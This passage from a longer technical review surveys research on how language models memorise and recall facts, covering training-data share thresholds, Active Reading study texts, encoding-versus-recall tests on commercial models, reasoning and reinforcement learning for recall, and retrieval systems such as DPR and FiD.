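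The models learned either almost nothing or a great deal from the biographies. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies scored near zero when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies scored near zero when they made up 30% of the text and about 80% when they made up 40%. When the share was fixed, scores jumped similarly at a certain model size, and that size was larger for smaller shares.

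Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed only 1,000 exposures, but they were trained only on biographies. Lack of capacity can't explain the difference, since 320,000 biographies of about 50 bits each hold 16 million bits, and 70 million parameters could store about 140 million at 2 bits each.

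Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Training minimises the average prediction error over all the text. Suppose that one more unit of capacity lowers the error on biographies by v, or the error on web text by w. Storing biographies then pays off only if

r × v > (1 − r) × w

At a share of 20%, v must be more than 4 times w, and at 40%, more than 1.5 times. The value of w falls as a model grows, because a large model has already captured the most useful patterns in web text. Biographies therefore become worth storing at a smaller share in a larger model.

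Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe a related problem in training. On average, a fact changes the parameters in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. A rare fact produces few changes, and thousands of changes from common text can overwrite them before the fact appears again.

Gu and colleagues found two ways to increase the total number of biographies that models memorised without changing the models' size. One was to drop some of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often. The other was to add compact rewordings of the facts. This matters for real models because factual sources are a tiny part of their training text. Wikipedia, for example, supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data for OLMo 2, an open model.

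### Blanking out names instead of random words

A model can also learn more from the same sentences if training concentrates on the facts in them. T5's ordinary gap-filling hides random stretches of text, about 15% of the tokens, and grammar or context often makes the missing words easy to guess. Salient span masking, a method that other Google researchers had introduced, uses a program to find Wikipedia sentences that contain names or dates and removes one name or date from each. The model can restore "January 1882" in a sentence about Roosevelt's birth only if it has stored that date.

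Roberts and colleagues used this method for the additional training that raised T5-11B from 42.3 to 51.0 on TriviaQA. They also tried several alternatives in order to find out what had caused the gain:

| Extra or alternative pretraining | Effect on closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences, one name or date removed | Large gain |
| The same sentences, random words removed | No significant gain |
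| Wikipedia articles, random words removed | Virtually none |
| Only Wikipedia from the start, for up to a trillion tokens | Much worse |

Neither the choice of Wikipedia nor the choice of sentences accounts for the gain. T5 had probably already been trained on most of these articles, since its web text includes much of Wikipedia. Training on Wikipedia alone gave poor results however long it ran. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the collection is small enough for a model to memorise its wording without learning much that helps it answer questions.

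The improvement was also uneven. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose only from 32.6 to 34.8. Filling in a missing name is close to answering a question, so the additional training may have helped T5 recall facts it had already stored rather than teaching it new ones.

### Writing text for a model to study

Another approach is to rewrite the training text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce its own study material. The model first reads a document and proposes ways to learn it, such as putting the events on a timeline, relating a new fact to a familiar one or explaining a passage in other words. It then applies each proposal separately, which produces many different texts about the same facts. In one version, the model is also told what kind of test to expect and imagines some questions before making its proposals.

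They tested the method on 3,449 questions from SimpleQA whose answers are in Wikipedia. OpenAI had selected the SimpleQA questions to be difficult for language models. Starting from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they trained on the articles behind the questions in several ways, with about 4 billion words of generated text for each method that generates any:

| Training on the source articles | Accuracy (%) |
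|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| The articles themselves, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 |
| None, but with the article supplied at test time | 65.9 |

The number of parameters is the same in every row, but accuracy ranges from 7.4% to 66.3%, so an 8-billion-parameter model has the capacity to store most of these facts. After training, it matched the score the untrained model got when given the article. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 90.6% with the articles, so a better reader could still get much more out of them.

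The evidence suggests that Active Reading did not win by happening to generate the test questions. For a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers contained the required information slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did, but were less effective as training data. Lin and colleagues suspect that the Active Reading texts worked better because they were more varied, as they repeated the same phrases less often.

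However, the experiment was also favourable because the researchers knew which articles the test would draw on, and these make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When they added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, accuracy fell substantially. One of the weaker models answered "Geoffrey Hinton" when asked who received a certain award in 2010, but he had won it in another year. Similar facts seem to have interfered with each other, as Bergadena and Milan did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

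Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They kept the number of training steps on the relevant articles the same, so the articles' share of the training fell from 80% to 2.5%. They don't know why ordinary text helps a model learn unrelated facts. Under Gu and colleagues' thresholds, a smaller share makes facts harder to learn, which seems at odds with this result. However, those thresholds also fall as models grow, and this model was over 100 times the size of the 70-million-parameter one.

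### An 8-billion-parameter expert on Wikipedia

Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. They trained a model, WikiExpert, on four passes through these tokens and an equal amount of ordinary text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. This training was in addition to Llama 3's original pretraining and more than half as large.

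| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 9.1 | 33.2 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 10.2 | 38.6 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

On SimpleQA, WikiExpert beat a Llama model with 50 times as many parameters and came close to DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many. This is the strongest evidence that training text can make up for having fewer parameters. It also shows that training can achieve more at a given size than Li's flat trend among newer models suggests.

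The advantage is limited to obscure facts. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, WikiExpert gained only 2 to 4 points and remained behind all the larger models. Missing information probably doesn't explain this, since Wikipedia contains the answers to Natural Questions. Most of those facts had probably appeared many times in Llama's original training data, so repeating them added little. The larger models' lead on common questions may come as much from better recall or a better understanding of the questions as from a larger store of facts.

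WikiExpert's 23.5% is also far below the 66.3% that the same base model reached when it studied only the relevant articles. The two tests differ somewhat, because SimpleQA includes questions without a Wikipedia source. The amount of generated text per article was not much smaller, counting all four passes, but WikiExpert had about a thousand times as many articles to learn. That may be more than 8 billion parameters can absorb, though the training may also have been less effective at that scale.

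Model size still mattered with the best study text. After Active Reading on the relevant articles, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 66.3%. The same table lists 75.8% for the larger model before this training. That figure is probably a mistake, because the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored only 17.1% on SimpleQA.

### How much text replaces how many parameters?

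Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that the gains from Active Reading eventually level off. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the contents of 265 documents, mostly stories, from a reading test called QuALITY, then asked it multiple-choice questions about them without letting it see them. With up to 700 million tokens of generated text, every existing method they tried levelled off below the accuracy of a system that could look up the documents. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to write the text raised the scores but did not prevent this.

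Accuracy kept rising with a mix of equal parts Active Reading texts and generated questions and answers. It grew in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, reaching 67.0% at 700 million tokens, slightly above the system with lookup. Accuracy improved further when the writing model focused each text on a particular question.

The question-answer pairs seem to help in two ways. Han and colleagues found that pairs taken from medical records, which have nothing to do with the stories, still improved accuracy on the stories. Those pairs can only have taught the model how to use the text it had been trained on. Pairs about the stories improved accuracy more, so they also supplied facts. Both effects fit the earlier fine-tuning results.

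They also repeated the training on four Qwen3 models and estimated how much generated text each would need to match lookup. The 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as many tokens as the original documents contain, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as many. The text needed is almost inversely proportional to size for these two models, since the larger has 8.2 times as many parameters and the smaller would need 8.0 times as much text.

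That rate may not hold elsewhere. The four models were trained on at most 88 million tokens, about 55 times the length of the original documents, so both figures come from extending fitted curves. The original documents also contain only about 1.6 million tokens, far too few to fill even the smallest model. When a model has that much spare capacity, extra text can make up for missing parameters by giving the model more chances to learn each fact. Once a model is close to its capacity, more text about the same facts can't help it store others.

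## Is the limit what a model stores or what it can recall?

A model that gets the capital of Micronesia wrong may never have stored the name (an encoding failure) or may have stored it but be unable to produce it (a recall failure). An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that lacks the fact has to learn it from more text, perhaps with more parameters, while a model that has stored it may only need help recalling it. To tell the two failures apart, researchers have to test the same fact twice, once in a context like the text the model learned from and once as an ordinary question.

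### Reciting a passage but failing the questions

In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang and colleagues gave BART further training on passages from SQuAD, hiding random words for it to restore. To test what it had retained, they hid the words that answer SQuAD's questions. A restored answer counted only if the model also got the next few words right. They then fine-tuned BART on questions about some of the passages and tested it on questions about the others, with people judging the answers.

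| Passages studied | Hidden answers restored (%) | Questions answered (%) | Questions answered without studying the passages (%) | Number of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 10 |
| 160 | 72.6 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 93 |
| 547 | 66.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 306 |

With 547 passages, BART could restore two thirds of the hidden answers but answered only 7% of the questions, two percentage points more than a model that had never been trained on the passages. The 30% in the first row means little because there were only ten questions, of which three were answered correctly.

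Part of the problem was that BART forgot much of what it had retained when it learned to answer questions. After fine-tuning, the model that had studied 160 passages restored only 10.9% of the hidden answers. Wang and colleagues then put markers around passages and questions to help the model keep the two tasks apart. With the markers, it still restored 51.4% after fine-tuning but answered only 10.8% of the questions, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar loss after fine-tuning on a specialist subject. Exact match on TriviaQA fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady.

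When BART was trained to write out the relevant passage before answering, its accuracy rose from 6.5% to 20.4% with 160 passages and from 6.9% to 11.8% with 547. One of its training passages gives "SoCal" as the usual abbreviation of Southern California. When asked for the abbreviation, BART answered "Southern California" before it was trained to recite. Afterwards, it reproduced the sentence from the passage and then answered "SoCal".

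### Storing a fact under the wrong cue

Before their work on capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li found a more extreme case in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They trained models on the same kind of invented biographies, of 100,000 people. Each person had only one biography, and its six sentences always followed the same order, from date of birth to place of work. The models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy.

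Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people. The models learned those answers but could answer only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Using a 682-million-parameter model, showing it each biography 1,350 times and trying many fine-tuning settings made little difference. Varying the text did:

| Training text for each person | Questions answered about the other half (%) |
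|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6 |

To see how the models had stored the facts, they trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. For models trained on one biography per person, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped from 2% to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to everything that came before it, including the date of birth and the university, rather than to the person's name alone, which is all that a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" supplies. Accuracy was much higher for the date of birth (33%), which always came straight after the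 name, than for the other attributes. For models trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six attributes as soon as the name had appeared.

This complicates the distinction between encoding and recall. The model has stored the employer in the sense that it can complete the biography, but it has hardly learned the connection it needs to answer a question about the employer. None of the fine-tuning that Allen-Zhu and Li tried could teach it that connection. Some recall failures therefore begin in pretraining and have to be fixed there.

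This problem is probably less severe in real models, because varied text about some people also helps models answer questions about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead of those biographies had no such effect.

Labelled examples could also solve the problem, even for facts they did not contain, if the model trained on them while it was still storing those facts. In another experiment, the training text mixed all the biographies, one per person, with questions and answers about half of the people. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. This took a great many labels, since questions made up 80% of the entries in the training text.

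### Profiling 2,150 facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and recall in commercial models using only the models' answers, because the models' training text and parameters are secret. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. For each fact, a language model with web search wrote and checked a set of questions.

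| Purpose | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The start of the article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowing, direct (two wordings) | Only a question asking who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowing, reverse (two wordings) | Only a question asking which band he formed | Love and Money |

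Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four other questions. Calderon and colleagues tested knowing both with and without "thinking", their term for text a model writes before its answer. Some models were trained to think this way, while others, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, had to be prompted. The encoding tests never allowed thinking, because a model might use it to work out an answer it had not stored.

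The table gives percentages of all facts for 8 of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known directly | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
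| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% and 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 34% and 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 12% and 11%, well above the 5% and 2% they had not encoded.

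### Does a larger model recall better?

Among the Gemma models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger helps it store more facts but doesn't necessarily help it recall them.

That conclusion depends on counting recall failures as a share of all facts. A model can only have a recall failure on a fact it has encoded, and the smallest Gemma had encoded few. Dividing the facts known directly by the facts encoded gives a different picture:

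| Gemma 3 parameters | Encoded (%) | Share of encoded facts known directly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.3 | 6 |
| 4 billion | 42.9 | 24 |
| 12 billion | 63.8 | 37 |
| 27 billion | 76.4 | 47 |

By this measure, recall improved with each increase in model size. The larger models presumably encode many obscure facts that the smaller models missed, so recall of any given fact probably improved even more. Larger models therefore do better on closed-book questions both because they encode more facts and because they recall more of the facts they encode. If Google trained the larger Gemma models on more text, some of the improvement could come from the extra text rather than the extra parameters.

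### Rare facts and reversed questions

Kandpal and colleagues treated poor accuracy on rare facts as a failure to learn them. To see whether recall was also involved, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that it encoded and knew directly:

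least-viewed: 0.945 × 0.633 ≈ 60%

most-viewed: 0.995 × 0.846 ≈ 84%

If the model had encoded the rarer facts as often as the common ones, the figure for the rarer facts would have risen only to 63%. Recall therefore accounts for about 21 points of the 24-point gap between the groups. The pattern was similar for ten of the models, but not for the three smallest Gemma models, which often lacked the rare facts altogether. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text.

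Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model that has read that Bobby Paterson was a band's bassist may be able to name him when given the band, but be unable to name the band when given his name, a problem known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74.0%. In a multiple-choice version, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any model, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the connection in both directions but can't always use it in reverse.

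The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which is the direction in which it learned the fact. The options may therefore turn a reverse question into a direct one, much as listing Palikir among the possible capitals removes the need to recall it.

Wording mattered less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more conversational versions.

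### Are the two tests comparable?

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. This makes encoding look easier than recall. The reverse questions widen the gap because both encoding tests ask for the same answer as the direct questions. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions. GPT-5 failed at least one of them for 17.1% of the facts it had encoded, or about 16% of all facts. This is about half the 34% obtained with all four questions, but more than three times the roughly 5% it had not encoded.

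The 0.5 threshold doesn't seem to matter much. Encoding remained close to complete in the leading models even when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99.

Guessing is harder to rule out, because the encoding tests give the model about 100 words of the article, which may narrow down the answer even if the model never stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues had a language model reject facts that seemed easy to guess from the text. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters passed for only 14% of the remaining facts, so most answers aren't obvious from the text. But a larger model can make better use of the same clues. If GPT-5 passed the encoding tests by guessing for about 6% of the facts, its encoding failures would be as common as its recall failures on direct questions. Testing the models on invented facts would help to show how often they pass by guessing.

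The choice of facts is a more serious limit on how far the result extends. Calderon and colleagues deliberately looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have encoded some. Facts in the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article also tend to appear on many other websites. The finding that leading models have encoded nearly everything therefore applies to facts of this kind. On the hardest tier of Li's test, the strongest models scored at most 28%. Many of those facts may be missing from the models, though Li's test doesn't separate encoding from recall. Encoding isn't complete even on the Wikipedia facts. GPT-5.2 encoded fewer of them than the older GPT-5, and over a quarter of the facts it couldn't produce even with thinking were ones it hadn't encoded.

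### Giving away the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for recall failures by giving models the first token of the correct answer and letting them write the rest. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They mostly used answers of at least two tokens, so that the hint would not be the whole answer.

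The hint corrected between 40% and 50% of the errors in 13 of the 16 models, and the other three were the least accurate models. This share did not fall as models grew, even though larger models made fewer errors without the hint. Replacing the hint with a random token lowered accuracy in every model.

But a correct first token could also help the model guess, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P might guess Paris. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues also tried a wrong first token, such as the L of London, that could begin the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability as the correct one. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates. If the model had no relevant knowledge, it should continue both tokens with equal confidence.

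The four models in this test were more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is clear evidence of some stored knowledge, but not of very much. Suppose that a model recognises the correct beginning for a share f of the questions and is at chance on the rest. It would then prefer the correct beginning in

f + (1 − f) / 2

of cases, which gives an f of between 20% and 33%. On that simple assumption, the models had no detectable knowledge of the answer to most of these questions. In the two Llama models that Sok and colleagues examined in detail, such questions made up nearly 60% of the errors. In the remaining errors, the correct beginning was among the candidates and the model had chosen another.

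### Why thinking helps

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts even when a question takes only one step, such as where a band played its first concert. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. Thinking could also make answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up by luck more often, but luck would not explain why these models became more consistent, giving the right answer more often across all eight attempts. The models may instead have worked out some answers from other facts, though this should be rare, because the questions are simple and a model is likely to know little else about facts it has not encoded.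 Prompting the Gemma models to think had a weaker effect, producing more occasional correct answers but making the models less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how this works. They used three models whose reasoning users can switch on or off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. The questions came from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. For each question, they drew 100 answers and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct, then

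pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer that the model gives only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. If reasoning only made such answers more frequent, its advantage should shrink as the number of attempts grows. The advantage persisted and often widened, so reasoning also produced answers that the models would almost never have given without it. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

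The first mechanism Gekhman and colleagues identified is extra computation. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, but later tokens can draw on the results for earlier ones, so writing more text before answering allows more processing. To isolate this effect, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching reasoning on does not explain the whole improvement. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

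In one example, the model answered without reasoning that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search. The model also answered 2018 when given the long filler, but not when given a single "Let me think".

The second mechanism is the recall of related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed those that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length. For example, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine. The facts apparently recreate something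 like the context in which the model first learned the answer, as Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests do by supplying the start of the article. BART's recited passages may have helped BART in the same way.

The two mechanisms were not fully separated, because the researchers removed statements that linked the answer to the question but left other mentions of the answer, so some of the lists may still have hinted at it. The importance of related facts also depends on the number of attempts. With normal reasoning, the model's accuracy on one attempt was about 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, and meaningless filler alone produced roughly three quarters or more of the gain. Over many attempts, filler fell further short of full reasoning, and the recalled facts accounted for much of the difference.

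Recalling facts can also make a model less accurate when those facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when all of these facts were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still correct less often, but the difference was much smaller, and some of it could be random variation in the accuracy estimates. Keeping only attempts whose facts were all true raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Selecting those attempts required a search engine, so a model working entirely from memory can't get this improvement.

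### Training a model to recall

If models often store facts without being able to produce them, labelled questions could help by training recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 45.2% when they forced it to skip reasoning and 60.1% when it reasoned as usual. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised the latter figure to 61.2%, which suggested that the model was not yet reasoning about facts as well as it could.

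They then applied reinforcement learning to questions from TriviaQA. For each question, the model wrote eight attempts, each consisting of some reasoning and an answer. An exact match earned 1 point, a longer reply containing the correct answer earned half a point, and a badly formatted reply lost a tenth of a point. Training made an attempt more or less likely according to how its reward r_k compared with the average of the eight:

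A_k = r_k − (r₁ + … + r₈) / 8

If two of the eight attempts are exactly right, A_k is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for each right one and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong in the same format, every A_k is zero and the model learns nothing about the answer. This method can only reinforce an answer the model has already produced, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it the correct answer.

Ma and Hewitt measured accuracy by having another language model extract a single answer from each reply, then checking whether that answer contained a reference answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own correct attempts from before training.

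| Test | Before training (%) | Fine-tuned on its own correct attempts (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Exact match on TriviaQA rose far more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase came from learning to reply with a short phrase. The 9.9-point gain in the table is a better estimate of the improvement in recall. Even that may be too high, since about a third of TriviaQA's test questions also appear, reworded, in the training set. The 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is more convincing, because none of the training questions came from that dataset.

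Labelled examples therefore improved answers to questions they were not written to cover. Because of how the rewards work, the examples are unlikely to have done this by supplying the missing facts. It is less clear what the model learned. Its reasoning grew slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, but Ma and Hewitt could not see that it had improved. Often the trained model stated the correct answer earlier. It may have learned to choose better among the answers it came up with. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also produced large gains in models that answered directly, without reasoning, so better recall doesn't depend on writing more text first.

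The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance. A model of this size has probably not stored most of the answers to such difficult questions, and better recall can't help with facts that aren't stored.

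## Does looking facts up remove the dependence on size?

Open-book systems find and read the right text instead of recalling the answer, so their accuracy should depend less on size. A model can learn both skills from labelled examples. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that this is why small open-book systems hold up better than much larger closed-book models on questions that don't repeat the training set.

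### Finding a passage and reading it

DrQA found its articles by matching words, which fails when the question and the text use different ones. A sentence about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", but a keyword search may miss it. The example comes from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, whose system, DPR, compares meanings instead. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and one network turned each passage p into a list of 768 numbers, E_P(p). A second network does the same for the question q. The relevance score is the dot product of the two lists:

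sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The passage lists don't depend on the question, so a computer can prepare them once and then only has to search for the highest scores.

Each training example consists of a question, a passage p⁺ that answers it and several passages p⁻ that don't. Training lowers

L = −ln [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

If the right passage scores 3 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, the fraction is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. This is a classification task in which the model learns to pick the right candidate. The passages that answer the other 127 questions in a training batch serve as wrong candidates, so these don't have to be collected separately. Adding a misleading passage that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%.

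A reader network then estimates how likely each of up to 100 of the best passages is to hold the answer. It also estimates the probability that the answer starts at word s, P_start(s), and that it ends at word t, P_end(t). From the passage most likely to hold the answer, it returns the span with the highest P_start(s) × P_end(t). This second stage is the extractive format, in which going from 32 to 2,048 labelled examples raised T5's scores on Natural Questions by about 5 to 15 points, depending on model size.

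### How many labels does a retriever need?

Trained on only 1,000 labelled questions, DPR found answers on Natural Questions more often than BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. Its accuracy kept rising as the training set grew to 59,000 questions, the full usable set. Some of the later rise may come from repeated questions.

A cleaner test is to train on one dataset and search for answers to the questions in another. The table shows how often the top 20 passages contained an answer. CuratedTREC is a small collection of questions from the TREC competitions and the web.

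| Retriever | WebQuestions (%) | CuratedTREC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, no training | 55.0 | 70.9 |
| DPR, trained only on Natural Questions | 69.9 | 86.3 |
| DPR, trained on four datasets including these | 75.0 | 89.1 |

Labels from Natural Questions alone produced about 75% to 85% of the improvement available on the other two datasets. The facts in closed-book training examples rarely transfer between datasets like this. On SQuAD, however, BM25 beat the trained retriever, DPR, by 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because the annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

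Retrieving better passages improved the answers. DPR scored 41.5 exact match on Natural Questions, while the same kind of reader scored 32.6 with BM25's passages. DPR also beat T5-11B, which scored 36.6 and has more than 30 times as many parameters as DPR's three networks combined (about 110 million each).

That comparison leaves out the index, which stores 768 numbers for each of 21 million passages. That is about 16 billion numbers, more than T5-11B has parameters, and the system also needs the text of the passages. Retrieval therefore moves the storage out of the model but doesn't eliminate it. Outside storage is easy to change, though, because adding an article to the index takes one pass through the passage network and no retraining.

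### New questions and rare facts

Lewis and colleagues scored open-book systems on the same groups of test questions they had used to show memorisation in closed-book systems. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) generates its answers with BART, so it is a useful comparison for closed-book BART. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) uses the 770-million-parameter T5 and processes 100 passages at once.

| Natural Questions test questions | BART, closed-book | RAG | T5-11B, closed-book | FiD |
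|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin in training | 67.6 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 71.3 |
| New question, answer occurs in training | 10.2 | 34.9 | 22.2 | 48.3 |
| Answer does not occur in training | 0.8 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 34.5 |
| Total | 26.5 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 51.4 |

Retrieval hardly changed BART's score on repeated questions but raised it from 0.8 to 24.8 on questions with unseen answers. FiD's lead over T5-11B also comes entirely from new questions. Compared with T5-11B, FiD loses about 2 points on repeated questions and gains about 17 on the rest, when each group is weighted by its share of the test.

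The lead doesn't appear on WebQuestions, where T5-11B scored 22.0 on questions with unseen answers and RAG scored 21.1. The answers in WebQuestions come from Freebase rather than Wikipedia, which may put systems that search Wikipedia at a disadvantage. T5-11B may also have stored many of the facts that people commonly search for in its 11 billion parameters.

Retrieval should help most with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 20 billion parameters. When they supplied 300 words from the right Wikipedia page, the usual pattern reversed: the models, like people, did best on the facts with the fewest matching documents. This may be because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and their articles shorter. Supplying three paragraphs chosen by a BM25 search instead raised accuracy at every level of frequency and removed most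 of the penalty on rare facts. A mild dependence on frequency remained because BM25 was slightly worse at finding rare facts.

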